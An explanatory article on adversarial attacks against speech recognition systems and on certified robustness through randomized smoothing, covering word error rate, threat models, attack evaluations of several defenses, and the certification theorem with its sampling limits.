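# Certified robustness for speech recognition: the cost of randomized smoothing for transcription and what certificates can guarantee

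## Speech recognition, small perturbations and worst-case accuracy

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and voice assistants, captioning services and call centres rely on it. The programs that do this, called recognizers, are now neural networks trained on anywhere from a thousand to more than a million hours of audio. The best of them get roughly nineteen words in twenty right on ordinary English recordings. But someone with the right software can compute a faint hiss that, when added to a recording, makes the recognizer output different text, even though a person can still easily understand the speech.

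Certified robustness is the attempt to prove a limit on that damage. A robustness certificate guarantees that any change to a recording below a stated size, even one nobody has tried, will alter the output by no more than a stated amount. Researchers first developed practical certificates of this kind for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, whereas a speech recognizer produces a sentence and has no fixed list to choose from.

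### From samples to words

A recording reaches a recognizer as a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a common format with 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Ten seconds of speech is a vector x of 160,000 numbers, or a point in 160,000-dimensional space. Software often rescales the samples to between −1 and 1, and the sizes below are on that scale.

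The recognizer next cuts the recording into short frames. DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, uses 50 frames a second, so a ten-second recording has 500. It is one of the recognizers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which label every frame. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to each of 28 labels: the 26 letters, a space, and a "blank" that stands for no letter. The simplest way to produce text is to take the most probable label in each frame, merge neighbouring repeats, and then delete the blanks. For example, the frame labels a, a, b, blank, blank, b collapse to "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging. The 500 frames can be labeled in 28 to the power 500 ways, a number with more than 700 digits. Many labelings collapse to the same text, but the number of possible texts still grows exponentially with the length of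 the recording.

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, instead uses an encoder network to turn the audio into a series of internal vectors and a decoder network to write the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one. The decoder chooses each token from more than 50,000 options, based on the audio and the tokens already written. Recognizers that use a large language model as their decoder generate text in the same way. Transducers move through the frames in order, as CTC does, but like Whisper they also take account of the text so far.

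The errors that attacks cause depend on the model's design, as Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) found in *TransferBreaker* when they compared Whisper with CTC models. Under attack, Whisper may repeat a phrase many times or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitling credit and a thank-you for watching. CTC errors stay closer to the damaged part of the audio and are typically wrong letters or words broken into malformed pieces, and the number of frames limits the output's length. Whisper's fluent errors are worse for readers because the transcript looks normal.

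### Counting errors

The standard score, word error rate (WER), is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate a transcript from the correct reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. Suppose a speaker says "please send the signed contract to the office before noon" and the recognizer writes "please send the sign contract to office before noon today". It has substituted "sign" for "signed", deleted the second "the" and inserted "today". These three errors in a ten-word reference give a WER of 30%. WER for a whole test set is usually the total number of errors in all the recordings divided by the total number of reference words, as in *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024).

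Two properties of WER matter for guarantees. WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions is unlimited, and it often does when Whisper gets stuck repeating text. WER also counts all words equally, so omitting "not" from a medical instruction raises it by the same amount as omitting "the".

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an ongoing comparison that covered 86 systems by March 2026. The most accurate on short English recordings, Cohere Labs Transcribe, averaged a WER of 5.42%. It generates tokens one at a time and transcribed 525 seconds of audio per second of computing. The best CTC system, Nvidia's Parakeet CTC 1.1B, made more errors (7.40%) but ran about five times as fast, at 2,730 seconds per second. The difference in speed is minor in everyday use but matters much more when a method has to run the recognizer thousands of times on one recording.

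### How big is a small change?

A perturbation, written δ, is a signal that someone adds to a recording, sample by sample, so that the recognizer receives x + δ. Its size here is its L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂: square every sample, add the squares, take the square root. The norm alone says little about loudness, because it grows with duration. A recording four times as long, at the same volume, has twice the norm. Researchers therefore also quote the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the perturbation with the speech it rides on:

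SNR = 20 log₁₀ (‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), in decibels (dB).

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation, and each 20 dB increase divides the perturbation's norm by ten. If a ten-second recording has 160,000 samples with a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.05, about 1,640 steps on the 16-bit scale, the recording's norm is 0.05 × √160,000 = 20.

| SNR | Norm of the recording ÷ norm of δ | Norm of δ in the example | Typical change to one sample, in 16-bit steps |
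|---|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 5.6 | 3.6 | 291 |
| 30 dB | 32 | 0.63 | 52 |
| 60 dB | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

At 15 dB a listener clearly hears the added sound, like chatter at the next table. Carlini and Wagner describe 31 dB as roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, which gives a sense of a perturbation near 30 dB. The match is approximate because their decibels compare the loudest samples, not the norms. A perturbation at 60 dB is about 30 dB quieter than that background noise and changes a typical sample by one or two of its 65,536 possible steps.

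People stop noticing a perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio somewhere between 20 and 30 dB. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) puts the threshold at 20 to 25 dB. Nafez and colleagues worked at 27 dB, where the perturbation has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, and judged from automatic quality scores that a faint hiss might still be audible in the pauses between words.

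The relationship between the two measures depends on the recording's duration. A perturbation of norm 0.63 corresponds to 30 dB in the ten-second example, but to 36 dB in a forty-second recording of the same loudness. A proof that holds up to a fixed norm therefore gives a weaker guarantee, in decibels, for long recordings than for short ones.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model states which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

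An untargeted attack aims for any wrong transcript, the more wrong the better. A targeted attack has to produce one particular sentence, customarily illustrated by "OK Google, browse to evil.com". Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since a misspelled word is of little use to an attacker. That was a fair view for voice assistants, but it fits less well now that recognizers also feed content moderation, keyword search and audit logs. Nafez and colleagues point out that in these uses an attacker may gain simply by making speech unintelligible to the recognizer.

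Untargeted attacks are also easier, because many more outputs count as success. They are the natural subject for a guarantee, because if no allowed perturbation can change the correct transcript, none can produce the attacker's sentence either. But a guarantee that tolerates a few word errors does not rule out a target that differs from the correct transcript by only those few words, such as the same instruction without its "not".

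A white-box attacker has the recognizer's parameters and can calculate how each of the 160,000 samples influences the output, while a black-box attacker must work from the recognizer's outputs or from a similar model. Many attackers fall somewhere in between. Nafez and colleagues trained a version of Whisper to resist attacks, with a WER of 12.0% on clean Polish speech, and attacked it at 27 dB with different levels of knowledge. An attacker who had only the public Whisper model from which the target was derived raised the WER to 24.2%. One who also knew the defense, and trained an imitation of the target on other data, raised it to 44.1%. Training the imitation on the target's own data raised it to 48.6%, and full white-box access to 57.5%. The recognizer and the size limit were the same throughout, so a robustness figure is of little use without its threat model.

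Threat models also differ in whether the attacker can tailor a perturbation to each recording or needs one that works on all of them, and in whether the attacker can edit the digital file or has to play the sound through a loudspeaker. Most of the mathematics of certificates concerns the harshest combination, in which an attacker who knows everything about the system edits the digital file and tailors the change to each recording.

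### Worst-case accuracy

Let f be the recognizer, y the correct transcript of x, and ε the largest perturbation norm that the threat model allows. Taking accuracy as one minus WER, the worst-case accuracy on a recording is

min over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of [1 − WER(f(x + δ), y)],

and the worst-case accuracy of the recognizer is the average of that minimum over the recordings in a test set. Every recording gets its own most damaging perturbation. The attacker's knowledge does not appear in the formula: the minimum is the same whoever looks for it, and better-informed attackers merely come closer to finding it.

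Accuracy under ordinary noise is an average over random perturbations rather than a minimum, and modern recognizers can do well on it. Nafez and colleagues trained an attack-resistant Whisper model whose word error rate was 12.0% on clean Polish speech and only 13.2% with background chatter at 15 dB.

Accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to worst-case accuracy. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested the largest Whisper model of the time, which had a WER of 1.6% on clean speech. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB raised the WER to 32.6%. An untargeted white-box attack at 40 dB, with one ten-thousandth of the noise's energy, raised it to 34.1%.

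Newer evidence supports this. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned a mid-sized Whisper on Polish, without any defense, and measured a WER of 9.6% on clean recordings and 12.9% with background chatter at 15 dB. Under attack at 27 dB, the WER rose to 86.7%, even though the attacker had access only to the public model from which the fine-tuned one was derived. They enforced the 27 dB limit by capping the perturbation at each individual sample rather than capping its L2 norm. Any perturbation within this cap also has an L2 norm within the 27 dB limit, so the result is also evidence of poor worst-case accuracy under an L2 constraint.

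The number of dimensions explains much of the gap between random and adversarial perturbations. Suppose one direction in the space of 160,000 dimensions harms the recognizer most. Random noise spreads over all directions, and typically only about 1/400 of its norm (one over the square root of 160,000) falls along the harmful one. An attacker can put the whole perturbation along that direction and do the same harm with a signal 400 times smaller, or 52 dB quieter. This estimate is rough, because real recognizers have many harmful directions and do not respond in proportion to the perturbation, but it is roughly comparable to the 40 dB gap that Olivier and Raj found for Whisper.

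Doing well on everyday corruptions does not predict doing well against attacks, or the reverse. Shah and colleagues tested a range of recognizers on everyday corruptions (noise, echo, accents, distant microphones) and on attacks tailored to each recording. Of the nine English systems in their main comparison, Wav2Vec 2.0 Large came last on the everyday corruptions but first against the tailored attacks, which added 31.1 points to its WER. Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B came second on the everyday corruptions, but the attacks added 69.1 points to its WER. The ranking under attack may be unreliable, because a model can look strong when the attack is poorly suited to it, but a noise benchmark still can't be used to infer worst-case accuracy.

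One way to estimate the minimum accuracy is to search for it with an attack algorithm, which adjusts δ step by step. Any bad transcript it finds shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search does not show that nothing worse exists, so attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that accuracy cannot fall below a certain level under any allowed perturbation, without testing each one. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two bounds, and for speech recognition the gap is often wide.

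Randomized smoothing, the main way to obtain certificates for large models, runs the model on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can hardly change how often the model gives each answer. A theorem uses this fact to derive a perturbation size below which the most common answer cannot change.

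## Attack experiments and the upper bound they give

An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for a simple reason. Let δ′ be the most damaging perturbation that the attack finds. Since δ′ is among the perturbations that the worst case ranges over,

1 − WER(f(x + δ′), y) ≥ min over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of [1 − WER(f(x + δ), y)].

The bound also holds for averages over a test set. If an attack produces a WER of 60%, worst-case accuracy on those recordings is at most 40%, and it may be far lower.

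In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the slack in this inequality the model's "obscurity" to an attack. It is the difference between the true worst-case loss and the loss under that attack. Unlike ordinary test error, which is unbiased, error under attack is always biased in the model's favour, and the bias can be huge. One image classifier with a denoising network in front of it had scored 75% under its designers' attack, but Uesato and colleagues brought it to 0%.

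Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to show only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that none exists. In practice, a failed attack is still some evidence of robustness. How much depends on a question raised by Uesato and colleagues, which is whether the test would have found damaging inputs if the model had any.

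### Why searches miss

Most white-box attacks use gradients. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the recognizer gives the correct transcript less probability, and computes its gradient, which is the direction to change each audio sample to raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the size limit, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It can fail on a fragile model because the gradient is misleading, the search stops too early, or the loss measures the wrong thing.

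Misleading gradients are the best-documented cause. If a defense rounds or compresses the audio, the output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero or undefined. If it adds random noise, every run gives a different gradient. If it passes the input through a long chain of computations, the gradient can vanish or explode. In each case, damaging perturbations may still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

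Athalye and colleagues used two general methods that later work on speech adopted. The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs with fresh noise. When a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs it as it is but calculates the gradient as if the step were a similar smooth function, often one that returns its input unchanged. This substitute gradient is slightly wrong, so the search needs more steps. They examined nine defenses for image classifiers accepted at a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

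They also listed signs of a broken search. An attacker who can see the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who can't, many steps should beat a single step, and a larger size limit should allow more harm. With no size limit, an attack should always succeed, since it can drown out the speech. If a defense's results violate any of these expectations, the search has probably failed to find adversarial examples that still exist.

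Stopping an attack too early can account for all of a defense's apparent robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a group of image classifiers that vote together, for which the original evaluation had reported 48% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, and with 250 it was 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Although the search then seemed to have converged, restarting it from different points lowered accuracy to 7%, a different kind of attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%.

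The choice of loss is a particular problem for speech because a tiny change to the audio usually changes no words, which leaves WER without a useful gradient. Attackers instead maximize the negative log-probability of the correct transcript, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a higher WER. Suppose a recognizer gives each correct word in a twenty-word sentence a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A perturbation that lowers one word's probability to one in a trillion raises the loss by about 27.5. A perturbation that lowers all twenty to 0.3, each now behind a rival at 0.6, raises it by only about 22. Maximizing the loss would therefore select the first perturbation, even though it causes one word error and the second causes twenty. Tramèr and colleagues found similar mismatches in several published evaluations, where even an attack that fully maximized the loss could have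 failed.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense it targets, and by 2019 researchers knew they needed such attacks to test defenses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing defenses "are quickly shown to be incorrect" and published guidelines for testing. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from major conferences, they defeated all thirteen, although almost all had already undergone adaptive evaluations. Often the original testers had reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defense. No single attack would have been enough for all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting an attack cannot be automated.

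One of the thirteen defenses was a speech detector that flagged a recording as suspicious if the transcript of its opening part disagreed with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of them nearly right, but the attacks didn't always succeed even with no limit on perturbation size. Tramèr and colleagues took that as a sign of an error in the evaluation. Their own version fooled both the recognizer and the detector every time. Fooling the detector as well as the recognizer raised the median perturbation, measured by its largest change to any sample, from 41 to 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, an increase of about an eighth.

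*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack by altering the defended model so that a damaging perturbation certainly exists, then running the attack on the altered model. If the attack can't find that perturbation, its failure on the real model is little evidence that the model is robust. Passing the test is encouraging, but any perturbations that would damage the real model may be harder to find than the planted one.

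Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the results for a classifier trained on attack examples, whose accuracy under attack stayed at 47%. This training method has held up better than most other defenses. Withstanding years of varied attacks is real evidence of robustness, but it does not establish a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

### A worked case: smoothing DeepSpeech2

The most detailed attack experiment on a smoothed recognizer is Olivier and Raj's, published in 2021. They attacked DeepSpeech2, a CTC recognizer, on the first 100 recordings of the "test-clean" set of LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English speech. Their main defense, a form of randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 16 copies of each recording and combines the transcripts by ROVER voting, which aligns them word by word and keeps the most frequent word at each position.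 They also fine-tuned the recognizer on noisy speech and call this version the trained defense. They proved a guarantee on WER, but computing it would have taken too many runs of the recognizer, so the figures below rest on attacks alone.

The untargeted attack was PGD with 50 steps. Against the smoothed models, it averaged gradients over 16 noisy runs at every step, or 800 forward and backward passes per recording. Olivier and Raj counted any WER above 100% as 100%.

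| SNR of the attack | Undefended | MP3 compression | Trained defense, σ = 0.01 | Trained defense, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| 35 dB | 63% | 59% | 31% | 34% |
| 30 dB | 89% | 71% | 43% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 100% | 79% | 59% | 60% |
| 20 dB | 100% | 100% | 81% | 77% |
| 15 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(For σ = 0.01 without an attack, another of the paper's tables has 11%.)

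Subtracting each figure from 100% gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for these recordings. Without a defense, the bound is 37% at 35 dB and zero at 25 dB. The zero is exact, because accuracy can't be any lower. With the trained defense at σ = 0.01, the bound is 69% at 35 dB and 41% at 25 dB. The table supports the claim that this attack does much less damage to the defended recognizer, but that recognizer's true worst-case accuracy could still be much lower than these bounds.

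Olivier and Raj describe their strongest defense as robust to all attacks that use inaudible noise. The untargeted results don't really support that claim. At 25 dB, around the level where they think people stop noticing a perturbation, the attack still causes about six errors for every ten words.

The claim fits their targeted attack better. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen sentence, such as "Really short test string". It has no fixed size limit and eventually produces most of the target sentence, so the useful measure is how loud the perturbation had to be.

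| Model | SNR at which the targeted attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 16 dB |
| Trained defense, σ = 0.01 | 14 dB |
| Trained defense, σ = 0.02 | 8 dB |

A perturbation at 14 dB is about 4.5 times larger than one at 27 dB, and one at 8 dB is about nine times larger, which anyone would hear. But the attack again gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that works, since one quieter than the 14 dB perturbation it found might also succeed. MP3 compression shows that a defense can look good against one attack and fail against another. It does almost as well as the trained defense at σ = 0.01 against the targeted attack (16 dB, compared with 14), but it hardly helps against the untargeted attack at 35 dB (59%, compared with 63% undefended).

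Olivier and Raj tested the effect of adapting the attack by running PGD on a trained defense with and without gradient averaging. Averaging raised the WER from 29% to 34% at 35 dB and from 66% to 70% at 20 dB, though the main results give 77% rather than 70% for what seems to be the same setting. The table's label gives σ as 0.02 and the accompanying text gives 0.01, but the 34% matches the main results for 0.02. Testing without averaging would have overstated the defended recognizer's accuracy by at least four or five points.

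The comparison is too limited to support their conclusion that the results reflect real robustness and not misleading gradients. It shows that one known remedy for misleading gradients, at one setting, moved the number by a few points. It doesn't show what more steps, more noisy runs per step or another loss would do. The attack also raised the average loss over separate noisy copies, whereas the recognizer's output is a vote among their transcripts.

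Their results for partial versions of the defense give a more specific reason for caution. Fine-tuning on noisy speech, with no noise at run time, left a WER of 50% at 35 dB. Adding the run-time noise lowered it to 30%, and adding the vote barely changed it (31%). The run-time noise therefore gave the largest improvement after fine-tuning, but it also makes gradients noisy, so some of the 20-point drop may reflect a harder search for the attack rather than a safer recognizer. The defense shows none of the cruder symptoms of this problem, since louder attacks do more harm and the WER reaches 100% by 15 dB.

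### The bound still moves

Attacks on speech recognition keep improving. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who must disrupt live speech without hearing the upcoming words in advance. The attack takes at least the first second of speech and uses a language model to predict how the sentence continues. A small neural network then uses the audio and the prediction to produce three seconds of perturbation. The target was Wav2Vec 2.0 Large, a CTC recognizer, and the perturbation had to be at least 20 dB quieter than the speech in the three seconds under attack. Measured over a whole twelve-second recording of constant loudness, a perturbation at that limit is about 26 dB quieter than the speech.

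The attack raised the WER over the whole test set from 2.05% to 35.63%. White noise at the same level had almost no effect, and the best earlier attack of this kind, adapted to the same victim model, raised it to 12.23%.

To estimate the most that gradient attacks could achieve, Xie and colleagues also ran PGD with access to the complete recording and the correct transcript. It reached 17.01%, which they read as evidence that predicted language makes up for missing audio. But an attacker with the whole recording can use any perturbation available to the live attacker, so it would do at least as well with a perfect search. The 17.01% therefore shows only what that particular search achieved in 40 steps per recording, whereas the rival network had trained on about 28,500 recordings. If PGD had been the only test, the upper bound on worst-case accuracy would be about 83% instead of about 64%.

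In the same experiment, the attack got weaker, at 23.53%, when the network received the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words instead of a guess. That is hard to explain if either version was close to the worst case. Results also fluctuated when Xie and colleagues changed the network's design, and in some conditions an alternative design did better than the main one.

The 35.63% figure applies to an attacker that needs no time to compute, but the full system took about two-thirds of a second. WER was 16.26% with a half-second delay and 18.89% with a one-second delay, and these figures are better guides to the danger for live speech. The delay doesn't matter for worst-case accuracy, which under the threat model depends only on whether a damaging perturbation exists.

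The damage also varied with recording length, which the average doesn't show. Median WER was 93.3% for recordings of 6 to 15 words, since three seconds covers most of a short sentence, and 27.2% for longer ones. An attacker who could spread the perturbation over the whole recording would have more options, so the bound is probably loosest for long recordings.

The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper-small, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its 4% on clean speech. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture and suggest that the two families of recognizer are robust in different ways. The test showed only that perturbations made for a CTC model don't transfer to Whisper-small. Olivier and Raj's white-box attack on Whisper itself did far more damage with a much quieter perturbation.

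One sensible response is to run many attacks and keep the worst result for each recording, which gives a tighter upper bound than any single attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this for image classifiers and plots the result against perturbation size, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on one chosen limit. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that published attacks differ in the correctness of their code and in how much computing they get, so a weak result may reflect the implementation.

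### Two defenses tested only by attack

Defenses without proofs continue to appear, and two from 2026 show how differently the same sort of evidence can turn out.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer, 2026) describes a defense that runs the neural network at a numerical precision picked at random for each input. The options are 32-bit numbers and two 16-bit formats that round differently. The choice rarely matters on clean speech, where the CTC model's WER was 2.04% or 2.05% at all three precisions, but adversarial perturbations are more sensitive to it.

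The experiments used targeted attacks on 100 recordings for each model. On the CTC model trained at 32 bits, the attack produced the exact target sentence every time when the recognizer also ran at 32 bits. The share of outputs that differed from the target was 28% in one 16-bit format, 83% in the other, and about 39% with random precision.

This protects less than it seems to. One time in three, the recognizer happens to use the same precision as the attacker. An output also counts as different from the target if a single word is wrong, and the WER against the attacker's sentence was only 10.9%, so the output still contained most of that sentence. Whisper did better, with a WER of 47%. Even when the output differs from the attacker's sentence, it may still not match what the speaker said.

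Pizarro and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that seeks a single perturbation that works at all three precisions. They ran it on the recognizer for which a companion detector, which looks for disagreement between precisions, had worked best. The attack produced the exact target on all 100 recordings, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defense can get around it. Because the attack minimizes the perturbation instead of keeping it under a fixed limit, the 100% success rate doesn't by itself give a bound at a particular SNR. The results support treating the defense as a low-overhead obstacle to attackers who don't know about it. Tramèr and colleagues had already used a very simple attack to cut the accuracy of an image defense that mixed models of different precision to 1.5%.

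The other defense passes the audio through a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of entries from learned codebooks and rebuilds it. A codec with few codebooks loses some of the speech, while one with many preserves both the speech and the perturbation. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, reported that an intermediate number, typically four to eight, gave the lowest WER under attack, and that the benefit persisted under adaptive attacks.

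The experiments capped the change to each audio sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. A perturbation that reaches a cap of 0.01 at every sample is not especially quiet, with an SNR of 14 dB for speech with a typical sample magnitude of 0.05. At that cap, PGD aimed at the recognizer alone gave the small "base" Whisper model a WER of 82% without a codec and 27% with DAC, the best of the three codecs tested on it.

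The adaptive attack, which accounted for the codec by computing gradients as if it left the audio unchanged, gave 8.7% for the same codec, recognizer and cap. The two tests used different numbers of recordings (1,000 and 500), but that can hardly explain a threefold difference. An attacker who knew about the codec did far less damage than one who didn't, which is close to a textbook sign that the attack's search isn't working.

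The adaptive attack's search had been stuck from the beginning, and the usual precautions had not caught it. Prescott and colleagues had varied the attack's settings and run it for up to 500 steps, and the WER had changed by less than 2%, which looks like convergence. In a revised version of the paper, retitled *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, they examined the loss itself and found that the attack had barely changed it.

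Prescott and colleagues then built an attack around a smooth approximation of how the codec chooses its codebook entries. It produced substantially higher WERs than the earlier attack at small and intermediate numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of an intermediate number largely disappeared. They now attribute that advantage to the earlier attack rather than to the codec, and they treat the earlier adaptive results as a baseline, not a definitive estimate of robustness.

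All of these WERs are valid bounds, including those from the attack that ignored the codec, because the bound doesn't depend on how the perturbation was found. With DAC at a cap of 0.01, base Whisper's worst-case accuracy on the recordings tested is therefore at most about 73%, and the adaptive attack's 8.7% WER does not lower this limit. Ranking the codecs or recommending a number of codebooks would require the attacks to fall equally short of the worst case in every configuration, which attack experiments cannot establish.

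## What randomized smoothing proves for a classifier

Attacks can give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a lower bound needs a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the proof that later work on smoothing builds on. The proof applies to classifiers, such as a keyword spotter that sorts one-second clips into "yes", "no", "stop" and so on.

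### The theorem

Take any classifier f, the base model, and add independent Gaussian noise to every sample of a recording x. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Since the noise is random, f may return different labels for different noisy copies of the same recording. The smoothed model g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P[f(x + noise) = c].

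Suppose that f returns label A with probability at least p, and that p is more than 1/2. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The certified radius R is σ if the base model returns A on 84% of noisy copies, 2σ at 97.7%, and 3σ at 99.87%.

Cohen and colleagues also gave a formula for the radius that uses the probability of the second most likely label. If that probability is at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). This is larger than σΦ⁻¹(p) when the remaining probability is spread over many labels, and equal to it when one other label has all of it. They found that one other label usually has most of it, so the simpler formula gives a radius that is only slightly smaller.

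The theorem holds for any base model f, whatever its size or design, even if its output is random. This is why smoothing works for large networks when most other proof methods do not. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, and it ensures that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs for which the smoothed label is correct and the certified radius is at least r. This share is a lower bound on the smoothed model's worst-case accuracy.

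### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

For a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of the clean recording form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of the perturbed recording form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. Given only that f returns A on at least a share p of the clean cloud, the proof finds the smallest share of the shifted cloud on which f could return A.

The worst possible base model assigns A to a region that contains a share p of the clean cloud and as little as possible of the shifted cloud. This region consists of the points where the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the clean cloud is lowest, with just enough points included to make up the share p. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

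For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio at a point z is

exp[(2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ²],

where δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Nothing else about z matters. The worst region is therefore a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

This reduces a problem in 160,000 dimensions to one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the clean cloud is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space has to extend to σΦ⁻¹(p) to contain a share p of it. The shifted cloud has the same spread and mean ‖δ‖, so the half-space contains a share

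Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of it. No base model that meets the condition can return A less often than this on noisy copies of the perturbed recording. The share is more than 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the theorem.

Earlier proofs for the same setup gave smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius, R, is the largest possible if only p is known about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, the half-space model satisfies the condition and still changes its label.

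A real network doesn't have one flat boundary, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond the certified radius R, and a small R is not evidence that the model is fragile. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the base model gives one label in an interval around the input and another label everywhere outside it. The smoothed label never changes, however large the perturbation, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

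### From theorem to certificate

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling. For one recording it works as follows:

1. Run the base model on a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent label as the candidate, A.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count the number k that receive label A.
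3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of A from k and n.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the formula in place of p and return A with the resulting radius. Otherwise abstain, which means issuing no certificate.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because a label that wins a small batch may have won partly by luck, and counting the same runs again would bias the result in that label's favor.

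Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which k or more of n runs would agree with probability α. The user chooses α as the acceptable chance of error, and Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.001. At that level, if 990 of 1,000 runs return A, the bound is about 0.976 and the certified radius is 1.98σ. The radius would be 2.33σ if the true probability were known to be 0.99, so having to estimate it from 1,000 runs reduces the radius by 0.35σ.

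Each certificate is false with probability at most α, so a few false certificates could inflate the certified accuracy over a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this. They certified 49% of 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.5. Their correction implies, with 99% confidence, that the true figure for those photographs is at least 48.2%.

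A deployed system also has to estimate the smoothed label from a limited number of runs, so an attacker can make it abstain even inside the certified radius. A perturbation slightly smaller than R can reduce A's probability to just over 1/2. The smoothed label is still A, but 100 runs are too few to establish which label is ahead, and the system has to abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a clear lead. By the formula from the proof, if p is 0.9993, A keeps at least 94% of the runs at half the certified radius but perhaps only 63% at nine-tenths of it.

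The prediction procedure also abstains on some inputs when there is no attack. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

### The limit set by sampling

Suppose the base model returns A on all n noisy copies. The data still can't show that p is 1, because a model with a slightly lower p could have produced the same result by chance. The probability of n agreeing runs is pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound solves pⁿ = α and equals α^(1/n). The certified radius can therefore never exceed

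σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

even for a model that returns A on every possible input. The table uses α = 0.001.

| Runs n | Bound on p if all runs agree | Radius if all runs agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.38σ | – |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

Fewer than ten runs can't produce a certificate at all at this α. With 16 runs, at least 15 have to agree.

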